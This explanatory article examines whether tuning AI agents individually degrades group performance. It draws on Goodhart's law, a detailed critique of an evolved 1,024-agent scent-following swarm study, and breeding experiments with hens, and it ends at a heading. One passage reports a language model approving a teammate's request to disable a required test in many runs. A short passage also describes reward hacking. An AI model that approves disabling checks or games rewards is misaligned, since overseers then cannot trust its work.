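# Does Tuning Individual AI Agents Harm the Group? Evidence from Evolved Swarms and Language-Model Agents

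## What counts as a group getting worse

AI agents are programs that repeatedly observe a situation and act on it. Developers mostly tune and test them one at a time. Suppose a company tunes a coding model until it tops a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems that the model works through alone. Customers then run thousands of copies that edit the same codebase, trade in the same market or queue for the same servers. If the company keeps tuning the model to raise its benchmark score, will the copies work together better, worse or about as well as before?

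Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact with one another. They add that software is so easy to copy that developers can pay to train a system once and run millions of instances. Takata, Maruyama and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization*, saw groups of 1,024 simulated agents get worse and suggest that this "almost always" happens. Whether that is right depends on what counts as getting worse and on how widely researchers have looked for it.

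### The basic terms

Much of the evidence comes from robot swarms, which are groups of simple robots that sense only their immediate surroundings and have no central control. Each robot has a controller, a program that turns its sensor readings into movements and is often a small neural network. As Kuckling (2023) explains in *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics*, designers set goals for the swarm but can program only the individual robots. They normally load the same controller into every robot, so the robots share the same parameters (the numbers that determine how a network behaves) and differ only in what they observe.

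Designers often find controllers with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm starts with a population of candidates, runs each one in simulation and gives it a score, called its fitness. It discards the low scorers, mixes and randomly alters the high scorers to make new candidates, and repeats this over many generations. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, names a satellite antenna as perhaps the most famous object evolved this way. Developers of language models rely more on reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. During training, they save copies of the model at particular points, called checkpoints.

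Both methods raise a chosen score. An individual score measures how well one agent does when tested alone or judged on its own results, while a group score measures how well a set of agents does together on a measure defined for the whole set. In evolutionary work, this choice is called the level of selection, and it determines whether candidates survive because of their own score or their group's.

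The same agents can have very different scores on the two measures. In a task from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), each of ten language-model agents took the right final action 96% of the time, and the team succeeded only if all ten did. If their errors were independent, the team would succeed 66.5% of the time (0.96 to the tenth power), and the observed rate was 68.9%. If one correct agent had been enough, the team would almost never have failed. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found a similar contrast in practice. As teams grew, the chance that at least one member solved a problem kept rising, while a vote among the members settled on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Every group score therefore depends on a rule for combining what the agents do, and changing that rule can change whether the group counts as getting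 worse.

A gap between 96% and 69% does not show that a group is getting worse. If each agent improves to 97%, the prediction for the team also rises, to about 74%. As long as the agents' errors stay independent and equally likely on every task, better individuals make better teams under either rule. A group can get worse while its members improve only if tuning changes how the copies affect one another or how their errors coincide.

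### Goodhart's law

A designer who wants a good group but tunes on the individual score is using that score as a stand-in for the group's performance, usually because it is easier to measure. Goodhart's law describes how this can go wrong. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once people use it to control the outcome. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens.

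In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest measurements also selects favourable noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, which produces a tall team that is less good than its height suggests. The extremal variant occurs when selection reaches a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may track storm damage closely up to its design speed but read too low beyond it. In the causal variant, acting on the system changes the relationship, as when an engineer picks a windy site and builds so many windmills there that they slow the wind. The adversarial variant requires another party with its own aims. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

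If regressional error is the only problem, a group chosen by individual scores should still end up better than before, but by less than those scores alone would lead one to expect. Manheim and Garrabrant note that high values of the measure still go with higher values of the goal than one would get without selecting.

The extremal variant can make the group score actually fall. The individual and group scores may agree across the range that early tuning explores, then diverge once tuning leaves that range. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in single language models. Early in training, a high reward goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's own training data, where superficial features earn the reward.

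Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, adds a case in which agents together leave the safe range, though none could do so alone. Each agent in the model controls its own quantity, x, which is also its measure. The shared goal is a constant plus the sum of every agent's x if that sum is at or below a threshold T. Above T, the goal is the constant minus the sum. Manheim's example is overfishing, where each fleet sees only its local catch and the whole stock collapses when the combined catch reaches some total.

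In an invented example, there are twenty boats, the threshold is 100 tonnes and the constant is zero. If each boat catches 4 tonnes, the total is 80 and so is the group's result. If each boat is tuned to catch 6 tonnes, the total rises to 120 and the group's result falls to minus 120. A test of one boat would show only the improvement from 4 to 6 tonnes. With ten boats, the same tuning would do no harm, because the total would be 60 tonnes, which is below the threshold.

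So a decline is possible in principle but not inevitable, even under hard tuning on an imperfect measure. Over-optimisation means continuing to tune on the individual score after this has stopped improving what the designer wants. It may do harm or merely waste effort. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the harmful case "strong" and the useless case "weak". It proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often the two disagree by a very large amount.

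Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to discrepancies that depend on the goal. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy, and represent optimisation by keeping only the cases where M exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. If G and ξ both follow bell curves and G has the larger variance, the expected goal keeps growing as the threshold rises. For example, if the two are independent and the goal has three times the variance of the discrepancy, each further point on the measure adds about three quarters of a point to the expected goal. Yet the correlation between measure and goal among the cases above the threshold shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign". In their other case, very large discrepancies are fairly common and tend to come with small values of the goal,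 and the expected goal falls to its minimum as the threshold rises.

A weakening correlation between individual and group scores therefore does not show that the group is getting worse. A designer can't determine from the theorems which case a given set of agents belongs to without testing the group, because the answer depends on a discrepancy nobody has measured in advance.

### Decline, missed gain and team shortfall

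A reader could sum up several different findings from group tests as "the group did badly". The scores below are invented, out of 100, and the individual score changes in the same way in every case.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual score | 50 | 80 | 81 | |
| Group score: decline | 40 | 70 | 50 | its own earlier value |
| Group score: missed gain | 40 | 60 | 65 | 85, from agents tuned as a group |
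| Group score: team shortfall | 40 | 55 | 60 | 75, from one agent doing the whole job |

A decline is a fall in the group score during tuning while the individual score holds or rises, like the drop from 70 to 50. A missed gain is a group score below what agents tuned as a group would reach, whether or not the score falls. The group at 65 is at its highest score so far but is 20 points below that level. A team shortfall is a group score below that of one agent of the same kind doing the whole job. The group in the bottom row has a team shortfall even though it improves at every checkpoint.

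The findings rest on different comparisons, so evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the others. A team shortfall may come from the overhead of passing messages rather than from tuning. A group whose score has declined to 50 may still beat a lone agent that scores 30. A decline does imply a missed gain, because anyone choosing among these checkpoints by group score would have kept the second, so the third is at least 20 points worse than it had to be. But a missed gain doesn't imply a decline. The remedies also differ, since stopping earlier avoids a decline but doesn't help a group that was improving throughout.

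Published results are easy to put in the wrong category. *TeamBench* (2026) compared teams with single agents across 13 models and found that the teams rarely did better on average. This is evidence about team shortfall, but the benchmark tested each model as it was, so it can't show whether tuning made any of them a worse teammate. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) tested eight language models in groups and found that group performance did not rise steadily with model size. A larger model doing worse in a group than a smaller one isn't enough to show decline, because the two can differ in their data and training methods as well as in how much they were tuned.

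A driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues comes closer. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Untuned models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. Joint performance got worse after tuning, but the two models had learned opposite conventions. Copies of either one would all have pulled over to the same side.

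### What "reliably" would require

One run in which the group score falls shows that a decline can happen. Evidence that tuning individuals reliably harms the group should show the score falling in most repetitions, across several tasks and group sizes, and under more than one tuning method.

Repetition means running the experiment again with a new random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting parameters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two sets of five. The averages looked as if they came from two different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). More seeds reduce this uncertainty. In *CRAX* (2026), a reinforcement-learning benchmark, the margin of error, averaged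 over tasks, was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

A smaller fall takes more seeds to establish, and halving its size quadruples the number needed. With the run-to-run variation measured for *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for trained models, establishing a difference of 5 points takes 16 seeds for each version compared, 3 points takes 44 and 2 points takes 99. A fall of 20 points would need very few. These calculations require the spread between independent runs, not the fluctuation between checkpoints within a run. The distinction is especially important for declines, because researchers identify them from successive checkpoints and could mistake a fluctuation for a decline.

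The claim that the individual score held steady needs the same care. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their coding agents ten times on the same 500 problems with identical settings. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

Even a hundred seeds would cover only one setting. Henderson and colleagues found that the best algorithm changed with the task. On one simulated body, an algorithm called DDPG averaged 5,037 points against 1,255 for another called TRPO, but on a second body TRPO won by 2,965 to 1,632. Group size can matter as much. In a software task from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a teammate asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a required test. The model approved in 22% of runs when one teammate made the request and in 43 to 48%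 when four, eight or sixteen backed it. An experimenter would therefore find that the approval rate roughly doubled between one teammate and four but barely changed between four and sixteen.

The tuning method also matters. An evolutionary algorithm keeps changing its candidates at random after the individual score has levelled off, so parameters that do not affect the score can drift, changing without selection for or against the change. Reinforcement learning changes parameters differently, so a decline that depends on drift might not appear there.

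This repetition would not show why the group score fell. To find the cause, the experimenter also needs a comparison group of agents tuned collectively, on the group score, from the same starting point and for just as long. If the comparison group's score does not fall but the individually tuned group's score does, the choice of score is the likely cause. If both fall, something else is the cause, perhaps long tuning in a simulator that differs from the test environment.

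## Simulated scent-following agents tuned alone and tested in a group of 1,024

Bacteria and many animals find food by chemotaxis, moving towards higher concentrations of a chemical. Ants communicate by laying chemicals called pheromones that other ants follow. Takata and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Sakana AI tuned a simulated agent alone to follow scent. They then put 1,024 copies of it on one field, where the only scent came from the copies, and recorded how the group's behaviour changed as the tuning went on.

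### The agent and its training

The agent is a disc with a radius of 20 units. It moves on a square field 600 units wide whose opposite edges join, so an agent that leaves on the right reappears on the left. It has five sensors around its rim and one at its centre, and each measures the strength of the scent there. At every step, a small neural network turns the six readings into a speed between 0 and 1 unit and a turn of at most 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. At full speed, the tightest circle an agent can drive in therefore has a radius of 20 units, the same as the agent's own.

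The network also has two context neurons, whose outputs return as inputs at the next step and give the agent a simple memory. Including a constant input added to each layer, nine inputs feed six hidden neurons, and seven hidden values feed four outputs. The tuning adjusted all 54 + 28 = 82 connection weights.

In each training trial, one agent starts on a field with five patches of scent in random places. The scent in each patch follows a bell curve with a peak between 0.2 and 1.0 and a standard deviation between 50 and 100 units. The scent fades at a rate of 0.001 per step, and the trial ends after 1,000 steps. The individual score is the total scent at the agent's position, added up over the trial. An agent scores well if it quickly reaches the peak of a strong patch and stays there.

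To tune the weights, the team used CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Many evolutionary algorithms keep a list of surviving candidates. CMA-ES instead keeps a description of the region where good candidates are likely to lie. As Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains, this region is a bell-shaped cloud in the space of all possible weights, which here has 82 dimensions. The cloud has a centre m, an overall width σ (the step size) and a shape C (the covariance matrix), which determines the directions in which the cloud is long or narrow. In every generation, the algorithm draws new candidates x from the cloud:

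x = m + σ · N(0, C)

Here N(0, C) is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero with shape C. The algorithm tests and ranks the candidates, and a weighted average of the better ones (often about half) becomes the new centre. It also spreads new candidates more widely along directions in which recent moves have led to better ones. To set the step size, it compares how far the centre has recently travelled with the distance expected from random moves. The steps get longer if successive moves point the same way, since the centre then travels further than expected, and shorter if the moves cancel out.

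Takata's team drew 100 candidates in each of 2,000 generations, starting from a spread of 0.1.

### The group test

Every tenth generation, the team took the best candidate, made 1,024 identical copies and ran them together for 5,000 steps. The field had no patches this time. Each agent laid scent of strength 1.0 on a three-by-three-unit square around its previous position, replacing any scent already there. The group score was the average amount of scent the agents collected. The results did not affect which candidates survived.

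An agent's own scent doesn't count towards its score, so an agent scores points only where other agents are or have recently been. The group score therefore rewards gathering and doesn't measure any work the group might do for an outsider, such as searching the field.

| Generation | One agent alone | 1,024 copies together | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Does not yet climb towards scent | Stay within small areas and collect little | Low |
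| 100 | Climbs towards scent but does not settle at the peak | Some stay local while others roam, in ant-like patterns | Intermediate |
| 500 | Goes to the peak and stays | Sit in stationary clusters of different sizes | Highest |
| 1,000 | Much as at 500 | Form slightly larger clusters that start to move | Falling |
| 2,000 | Much as at 500 | Form moving clusters | About the level of generation 100 |

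Between generations 500 and 2,000, the group lost roughly everything it had gained since generation 100. This is a decline as defined in the previous section. The individual score stayed flat over the same period, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the decline.

Individual agents collected very different amounts, which the average does not show. At generation 500, many agents had settled in large clusters and collected the maximum, while others had not and collected nothing. In later generations, the amounts spread over the whole range. A designer who cared most about the worst-off agents would not necessarily prefer generation 500, and one who wanted the group to cover ground might choose generation 100.

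### Ten runs and the words "almost always"

The phrase "almost always" comes from the abstract of the preprint, which Takata and colleagues posted on 3 December 2024. The curves showing the rise and fall come from a single random seed, which they describe as representative.

They ran ten seeds and plotted group scores against individual scores for all of them. Once the individual score passed a certain level, the group scores spread out. They conclude that the individual score doesn't uniquely determine the group score. The data support this well, but it is a much weaker claim than "almost always". A spread would appear whether every run rose and fell like the representative one or the group score ended high in some runs and low in others.

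The team claims "almost always" but doesn't report how many runs had a drop in the group score after the individual score levelled off. Even if the group score dropped in ten out of ten runs, that would show, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that it drops in more than about 74% of runs. That figure would apply only to one task, one group size and one algorithm.

The decline in the representative run is probably real, though how often such declines happen is unknown. Any fluctuating curve is lower after its highest point, and the choice of test agent adds some noise. The best of 100 candidates on randomly placed patches is partly lucky, and its copies may form a better or worse group than those of a typical candidate from the same generation. But the published curves are moving averages, and the group was tested about 150 times between generations 500 and 2,000, so a long fall followed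 by a stable lower level is hard to attribute to one lucky checkpoint.

### Does weaker sensor-motor coupling explain the fall?

The abstract also ties the decline to "reduced sensor-motor coupling", meaning that the agents' movements came to depend less on what their sensors registered. Takata and colleagues measured this dependence with mutual information, which is the amount that one quantity reveals about another. They calculated it as

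MI(I; O) = H(I) + H(O) − H(I, O)

where I stands for the sensor inputs and O for the motor outputs. H is entropy, a measure of how varied or unpredictable something is, often expressed in bits. H(I, O) is the entropy of inputs and outputs taken together.

Suppose a sensor reads "strong" half the time and "weak" half the time, which gives it an entropy of one bit. One agent stops whenever the reading is strong and drives whenever it is weak. The reading determines the movement, so the mutual information between the two is also one bit. Another agent stops or drives at random. Its movements are just as varied, but they can't be predicted from the readings, so the mutual information is zero.

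H(O|I) is the part of the motor entropy that the sensors don't explain, and the team attributes it to the agent's internal state, including its context neurons. In the representative run, the mutual information was higher than this remainder overall. It peaked at about generation 100 and then dropped sharply. The team reports that it was lowest at generation 500, exactly when the group score was highest.

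For each of the ten seeds, the team calculated the correlation between mutual information and group score in the later generations. The correlations ranged from −0.91 to 0.03, with a mean of −0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.26, so groups tended to score better when coupling was weaker. The mean is about five standard errors below zero, which makes the direction of this relationship better established than the decline itself. The relationship is not tight in most runs, since a correlation of −0.41 corresponds to about 17% of the variation in group score.

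This is difficult to reconcile with the abstract. If groups did better when coupling was weaker, a loss of coupling can't be a simple explanation for why they got worse. Both statements can be true only in the loose sense that coupling was lower after generation 100 than at generation 100, and the decline happened in that period. The best group scores also occurred in that period.

A third invented agent illustrates a possible explanation. It follows the same rule as the first, stopping when the scent is strong and driving when it is weak, but it has parked where the reading is always strong. Its readings and movements no longer vary, so both entropies and the mutual information are zero. Yet it is as responsive as the first agent, because it would still drive off if the scent disappeared.

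Most agents at generation 500 sat in clusters and collected scent continuously, which gave them a high score and little variation in their motor outputs. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the outputs, so it had to be low. When the clusters began to move in later generations, the outputs could vary more. The negative correlation may therefore reflect how much the agents moved rather than how sensitive they were to scent.

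The estimates may also be biased because the team sorted sensor and motor values into very narrow bins. Each bin was 0.01 wide, which gives about 100 levels per sensor and a trillion possible combinations for six sensors, but a group test has only 5,000 steps. If the team computed the entropies over all six sensors together, as the formulas imply, a moving agent would rarely meet the same combination twice. Each combination would then appear to predict the movement that accompanied it, even if the movement was random. This would inflate the mutual information and shrink the remainder, and could explain why the environment was found to contribute more to behaviour than the agents' internal states did.

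### The journal version

In 2026, Takata, Tang and colleagues published the work in the journal *Collective Intelligence* under a new title, *Evolution of collective behavior from individually optimized chemotactic agents*, and with a reworded abstract. They still report that the group's performance degraded in later generations while individual performance stayed high, but the abstract no longer claims that over-optimisation "almost always" harms the group.

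Another change goes in the opposite direction, making the causal claim stronger. In the preprint's abstract, the decline occurred "when" the agents developed reduced coupling, but in the journal's it occurred "because" they did. The correlations in the preprint count against the stronger claim.

The journal abstract ends with a new conclusion, that "incentives for individual variation worked against the collective interest". This does not seem to follow from the experiment described in the preprint. The training rewarded one agent for collecting scent and contained no incentive for agents to differ, and all the copies in a group had the same weights. The copies did collect different amounts of scent, but these differences were largest when the group score was highest. In the preprint, the team credits the group's success to diversity among its members.

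Both abstracts also mention "simplified neural architectures." The network had the same 82 weights throughout, so the phrase presumably refers to its activity. After generation 500, the two context neurons output only 0 or 1. Before that, they produced a wide range of values.

### Drift as an explanation

Takata and colleagues explain the decline differently in the preprint's discussion section. They suggest that once the individual score had levelled off, the connection weights probably drifted at random among values that were equally good for a lone agent, and the group score happened to fall as they drifted.

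Researchers on evolutionary algorithms have long studied this kind of change. *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (2007) describes equally good solutions as plateaus in a landscape of scores. *Evolving Graphs with Semantic Neutral Drift* (2018) distinguishes changes to inactive parts of a solution from changes to active parts that leave the score the same. For the scent-followers, a weight that barely affects a lone agent can strongly affect one in a crowd.

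Drift can also alter the behaviour of robots. In *Evolvability Is Inevitable* (2013), neural networks steered simulated wheeled robots through a maze. Each population started out uniform and diversified through drift for 250 generations, in 50 runs. The study sorted the robots by how they behaved in the maze, not by how well they did.

CMA-ES can drift because it uses only the ranking of the candidates, not the size of the differences between them. When all 100 candidates find the scent about equally well, it still ranks them and moves the centre of the cloud towards the top half, even though the ranking then depends largely on tiny differences and on luck with the placement of the patches. Hansen works out the extreme case of completely random selection, in which the centre wanders but its expected position stays the same, and the step size grows on average.

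Aimless wandering can lower the group score more often than it raises it, depending on where the search starts. Suppose that 1,000 controllers are equally good at finding scent alone, but copies of only 50 of them form excellent groups. A search that starts among the 50 and wanders for long enough will probably end up among the other 950, so the group score will fall. If the search starts among the 950, the score could rise or fall, but it could not fall by much.

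Drift would fit both the representative run, in which the group score peaked, fell and then settled at a lower level, and the spread across the ten seeds, because each run would drift in its own direction. The team adds that this kind of evolution may tend towards moving clusters. If drift is the right explanation, though, a group that is unusually good when the individual score levels off is likely to get worse, while a poor one may well improve, so the result doesn't show that over-optimisation almost always harms the group.

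"Over-optimisation" usually means that an algorithm raises one score so far that it damages something else. Under drift, the algorithm is no longer improving the individual score, and the harm is accidental. But selection may also have continued to favour small advantages that don't show on the plotted curve, in which case the usual meaning would apply.

An experiment could help to decide between drift and selection. Someone could take the controller from generation 500, change its weights at random, keep the versions that still find scent equally well alone, and test each in a group. If most of the groups did worse than the original, drift would be enough to explain the fall. If most did as well, selection must have been pushing the controllers in a particular direction. The preprint contains no such test.

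### How the group test differs from training

Drift matters only if the group test depends on behaviour that doesn't affect performance in training. The field size and the rate of scent fading were the same in training and in the group test, but much else differed.

One difference between training and the group test is crowding. During training, the agent had the whole field to itself. In the test, 1,024 agents, each a disc with a radius of 20 units, shared a field of 360,000 square units. Their combined area is about 1.29 million square units, or about 3.6 times that of the field, so they must overlap. On average, each agent has a square of field less than 19 units wide, so its rim sensors, 20 units from its centre, often lie beyond the centre of its nearest neighbour.

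The group test also lasts five times as long as a training trial, so four fifths of it takes place after step 1,000, when the trials ended. Because the context neurons carry information from one step to the next, a controller could behave well for 1,000 steps and then behave differently without affecting its individual score.

The scent differs in shape and source between training and the group. In training, it forms broad hills that stay in place and fade. Even the steepest possible patch varies by less than half a unit of strength across the 40-unit width of an agent's body. In the group, the scent forms strips three units wide, where the strength can jump from 0 to 1 over a very short distance. Other agents lay and constantly renew these strips, which move with them. A lone agent can therefore reach a fixed target at the top of a patch, whereas agents in a cluster follow one another.

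The experiment therefore changed several things at once, and the preprint doesn't separate their effects. The group score may fall only when many bodies overlap, or it may also fall with ten agents in 1,000 steps. Tests with 2, 16 and 128 copies, and with shorter runs, would show which. The pattern also resembles a known problem in robotics, where tuning robots for too long in a simulator can make them perform worse in the real world. In terms of Goodhart's law, it would be an extremal failure, because the individual score was a reasonable guide to the group score only up to generation 500.

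### What the rule-based agents show

The team also built an agent by hand, with the same body, sensors and motors but no neural network or memory. Its movement depends only on which sensor has the strongest reading. If it is the front sensor, the agent drives straight ahead at full speed. If it is another sensor on the rim, the agent slows down and turns towards that sensor, more sharply for sensors further back. If it is the centre sensor, the agent stops.

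The team used this agent mainly to check whether the evolved agents had learned to follow scent. They placed both kinds in the same scent field and compared their movements step by step. From about generation 100, the two moved almost in unison, so the evolved agents had learned the basic skill in about the first 5% of the 2,000 generations.

The team then ran 1,024 copies of the rule-based agent together. Unlike the evolved agents, the copies did not split into high and low collectors, or into agents that roamed and agents that stayed put. The team concludes that such differences develop only in agents with an internal state, such as that of a neural network.

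The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. The hand-built agent lacks memory, but it also has only six possible movements, while the evolved network can combine all its readings into any speed and turn within its limits. Removing only the context neurons from an evolved network would have been a cleaner test of whether memory matters.

Two kinds of agent that moved almost identically when alone formed visibly different groups, so even closely observing one agent can fail to predict how its copies will behave together. The comparison provides little evidence about the decline, because the hand-built agent never changes and has no later generations to get worse.

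### The missing comparison with group tuning

Takata's team reports no run in which agents were selected by the group's score, and that comparison is needed to find the cause of a decline.

*Environment induced emergence of collective behaviour in evolving swarms with limited sensing* (van Diggelen, Luo and colleagues, 2022) showed that such a run is feasible, using a similar task. Simulated robots had to move towards higher values of some feature of the environment, such as light. Each robot had no memory and could measure the value only at its own position, so it couldn't work out the right direction alone. It could also sense the distance and heading of the nearest neighbour on each of its four sides. All robots in a swarm had the same controller, and the algorithm scored each controller by the average value at all the robots' positions over the whole trial. The group score for the scent-followers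 uses almost the same formula, but in this study the score decided which controllers survived. The evolved swarms solved the task and began to move together, although the score did not directly reward moving together.

Saving computation is one plausible reason for tuning agents alone. A solo trial involves one agent for 1,000 steps, while a group test involves 1,024 agents for 5,000 steps, or 5,120 times as many agent-steps. With one trial for each of 100 candidates in 2,000 generations, tuning would take 200 million agent-steps with solo trials and about a trillion with full-group trials. A compromise would be to tune agents in groups of 16 for 1,000 steps, which takes only 16 times as many agent-steps as tuning them alone, and to keep the full group for the tests.

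*Collective is different* (2025) makes this sort of comparison in a model of three living cells, which exchange signals until they settle into a pattern. The aim is to settle quickly and with few errors. The study first found the settings that work best when all three cells share them. It then held two cells at those settings and optimised the third for its own benefit. The new settings let the third cell finish faster with the same error rate. But when all three cells used them, the system made more errors and was far slower than it could have been at that error rate.

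That result is a missed gain, since nothing got worse during tuning. For the scent-followers, a group-tuned run from the same starting weights could test for both a missed gain and a decline. It would also test the drift explanation. Selection on the group score works against any drift that breaks up the clusters, so the group score should stay near its peak. If it fell anyway, drift in weights that don't affect the individual score could not be the whole explanation.

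## Selecting the best individuals or the best groups: hens and foraging robots

Animal breeders and roboticists have compared selection by individual score with selection by group score, which Takata's team did not do. Breeding theory predicts when selecting the best individuals will make a group worse.

### When selecting individuals lowers the group

A breeder who selects the heaviest pig in a pen may be selecting the one that eats the others' food. Griffing (1967), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups I*, accounted for this by giving each genotype two effects, a direct one on its own performance and an "associate" one on the other members of its group. Bijma, Muir and van Arendonk extended this theory in *Multilevel selection 1* because standard breeding theory could not explain why some traits fail to respond when breeders select individuals. The same reasoning applies to robot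 controllers that an evolutionary algorithm selects.

Let D be a type's effect on its own score, S its effect on the score of each groupmate, and n the group size. An agent's score is its own D plus the S of each of its n − 1 groupmates. What one agent adds to the scores of the whole group is

T = D + (n − 1)S

The groups' average score equals the average of T, so the group gets better when selection raises T and worse when selection lowers it.

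Selection raises the average of an inherited quantity if its covariance with the score used for selecting is positive, and lowers it if the covariance is negative. Covariance (cov) is positive if two quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be low when the other is high. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance (var), which is never negative.

Suppose a designer tests each agent alone. Its score is D, and the change in the group has the sign of

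cov(T, D) = var(D) + (n − 1)cov(D, S)

The sign is the same if the designer tests each agent among unrelated partners and selects on its own score. The partners then affect that score at random, regardless of the agent's own D or S. The first term is what the selected agents gain for themselves, and the second is their effect on everyone else. If agents that do well for themselves tend to harm their groupmates, the second term is negative, and it becomes more negative as the group gets larger.

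When an agent is instead tested among its own copies, every groupmate has the same S as it does. Its score is then D + (n − 1)S, which is T, so the change in the group has the sign of cov(T, T), or var(T), which is never negative. An agent that pushes its neighbours aside now lowers its own score, because its neighbours do the same to it.

For example, let var(D) = 1 and cov(D, S) = −0.2. For each extra point an agent gains for itself, each groupmate then loses 0.2 points on average. In a group of five, the four others lose 0.8 points in total, so the group gains 0.2. In a group of nine, the eight others lose 1.6 points, so the group loses 0.6. Selecting the same agents by the same solo test would therefore improve the group of five but harm the group of nine.

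In this example, a group of six breaks even, because the others together lose exactly what the agent gains. Competition for a fixed supply therefore cannot cause a decline by itself, since it only moves points from one agent to another. For the group to decline, the others must together lose more than the agent gains, as happens when agents fight, block each other or spoil what they compete for.

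The formula rests on three assumptions:

- The changes are small. It describes one step from the current population, and the variances and covariances can themselves change as selection goes on.
- The effects add up. A threshold like the one in the overfishing example, where the twentieth boat does far more damage than the tenth, breaks this assumption.
- D is the same in company as it is alone. If it isn't, var(D) has to give way to the covariance between an agent's D when alone and its D in a group, which can be negative.

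The formula also can't predict changes caused by drift alone. If all the candidates score equally well alone, var(D) is zero, so cov(D, S) and the predicted change are also zero. S can still change by chance, and the group score can change with it. If drift caused the decline of the scent-following agents, the formula would neither have predicted it nor ruled it out.

Testing agents in groups is only a partial remedy if the test groups are smaller than the real ones. Griffing (1968) showed in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups II* that the average can fall under either individual or group selection when the population later lives in groups of a different size from those used for selection. In the example above, this happens if S is exactly −0.2 times D for every type. In groups of five copies, T is then 0.2 times D, so the best groups consist of the agents with the highest D. In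 groups of nine, T is −0.6 times D, and those same agents make the worst groups. Tuning the scent-followers in groups of 16 to save computation would carry this risk, because the final test used 1,024.

### Hens in shared cages

The best-known evidence comes from laying hens, which farmers commonly kept several to a cage. In an interview, Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), the animal breeder William Muir said that nobody could tell which hen in a shared cage had laid which egg, so breeders tested hens in single cages. This gave them a score for each bird, but they were selecting on D alone for birds that would live in groups, and by Muir's account they "did not make much progress".

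Muir suspected that competition was the cause, because as a doctoral student he had seen something similar in flour beetles. He had selected beetles that survived in a group on very little food. Their descendants grew faster, reached the pupal stage first and ate the slower ones.

In 1982, Muir began selecting a line of White Leghorn hens by group, an experiment he reports in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996). He housed each cockerel's daughters in a shared cage and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the hens in its cage performed as a group. For comparison, he maintained an unselected line in single cages.

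The share of the selected line that died within the year fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. That was about the same as the 9.1% in the unselected line, whose birds had no cagemates to attack them. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, and the number of eggs per hen placed in a cage rose from 91 to 237 a year. Most of the increase in eggs came from longer survival, since the laying rate of living hens rose by only about a third, from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred hen-days.

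Birds in the unselected line lived alone, so their results don't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages over the same years. Better feed or care could have contributed to the fall from 68% to 8.8%, but small improvements of that kind are unlikely to explain such a large change.

Popular accounts describe a different experiment. According to Prosocial World's introduction to the interview, Muir bred from the most productive hen in each nine-hen cage, until six of the nine hens in a cage were dead and the three survivors had plucked one another's feathers. Purdue Alumnus describes two cages of nine, one with average birds and one with the most prolific layers from different cages. National Geographic's *The problem with superchickens* says Muir bred "superchickens" for a few generations and compared them with regular chickens.

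Muir's 1996 abstract mentions no line bred from the best hen in each cage. Such a line would also have been hard to breed because, as Muir says in the same interview, you can't tell which hen laid which egg in a shared cage. A companion paper, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996), compared three stocks with untrimmed beaks, in single cages and in cages of twelve: the group-selected line after seven generations, the randomly bred line it came from, and a commercial strain. The violent hens in the popular story may well have been commercial birds, since Muir says in the interview that he used a poultry company's hens to demonstrate his results. If so, the story compares two stocks with different histories, not two lines bred in parallel from the same start.

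Muir's later account is closer to the popular one. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, state that the hen experiments started both methods from the same base population, and that individual selection made survival worse. They also describe heavy feather pecking and lower egg production in the individually selected birds, but give no figures for either. The hen experiments are therefore strong evidence that group selection can rescue a group that is doing very badly, but much weaker evidence that individual selection caused a decline.

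### Quail caged with relatives or strangers

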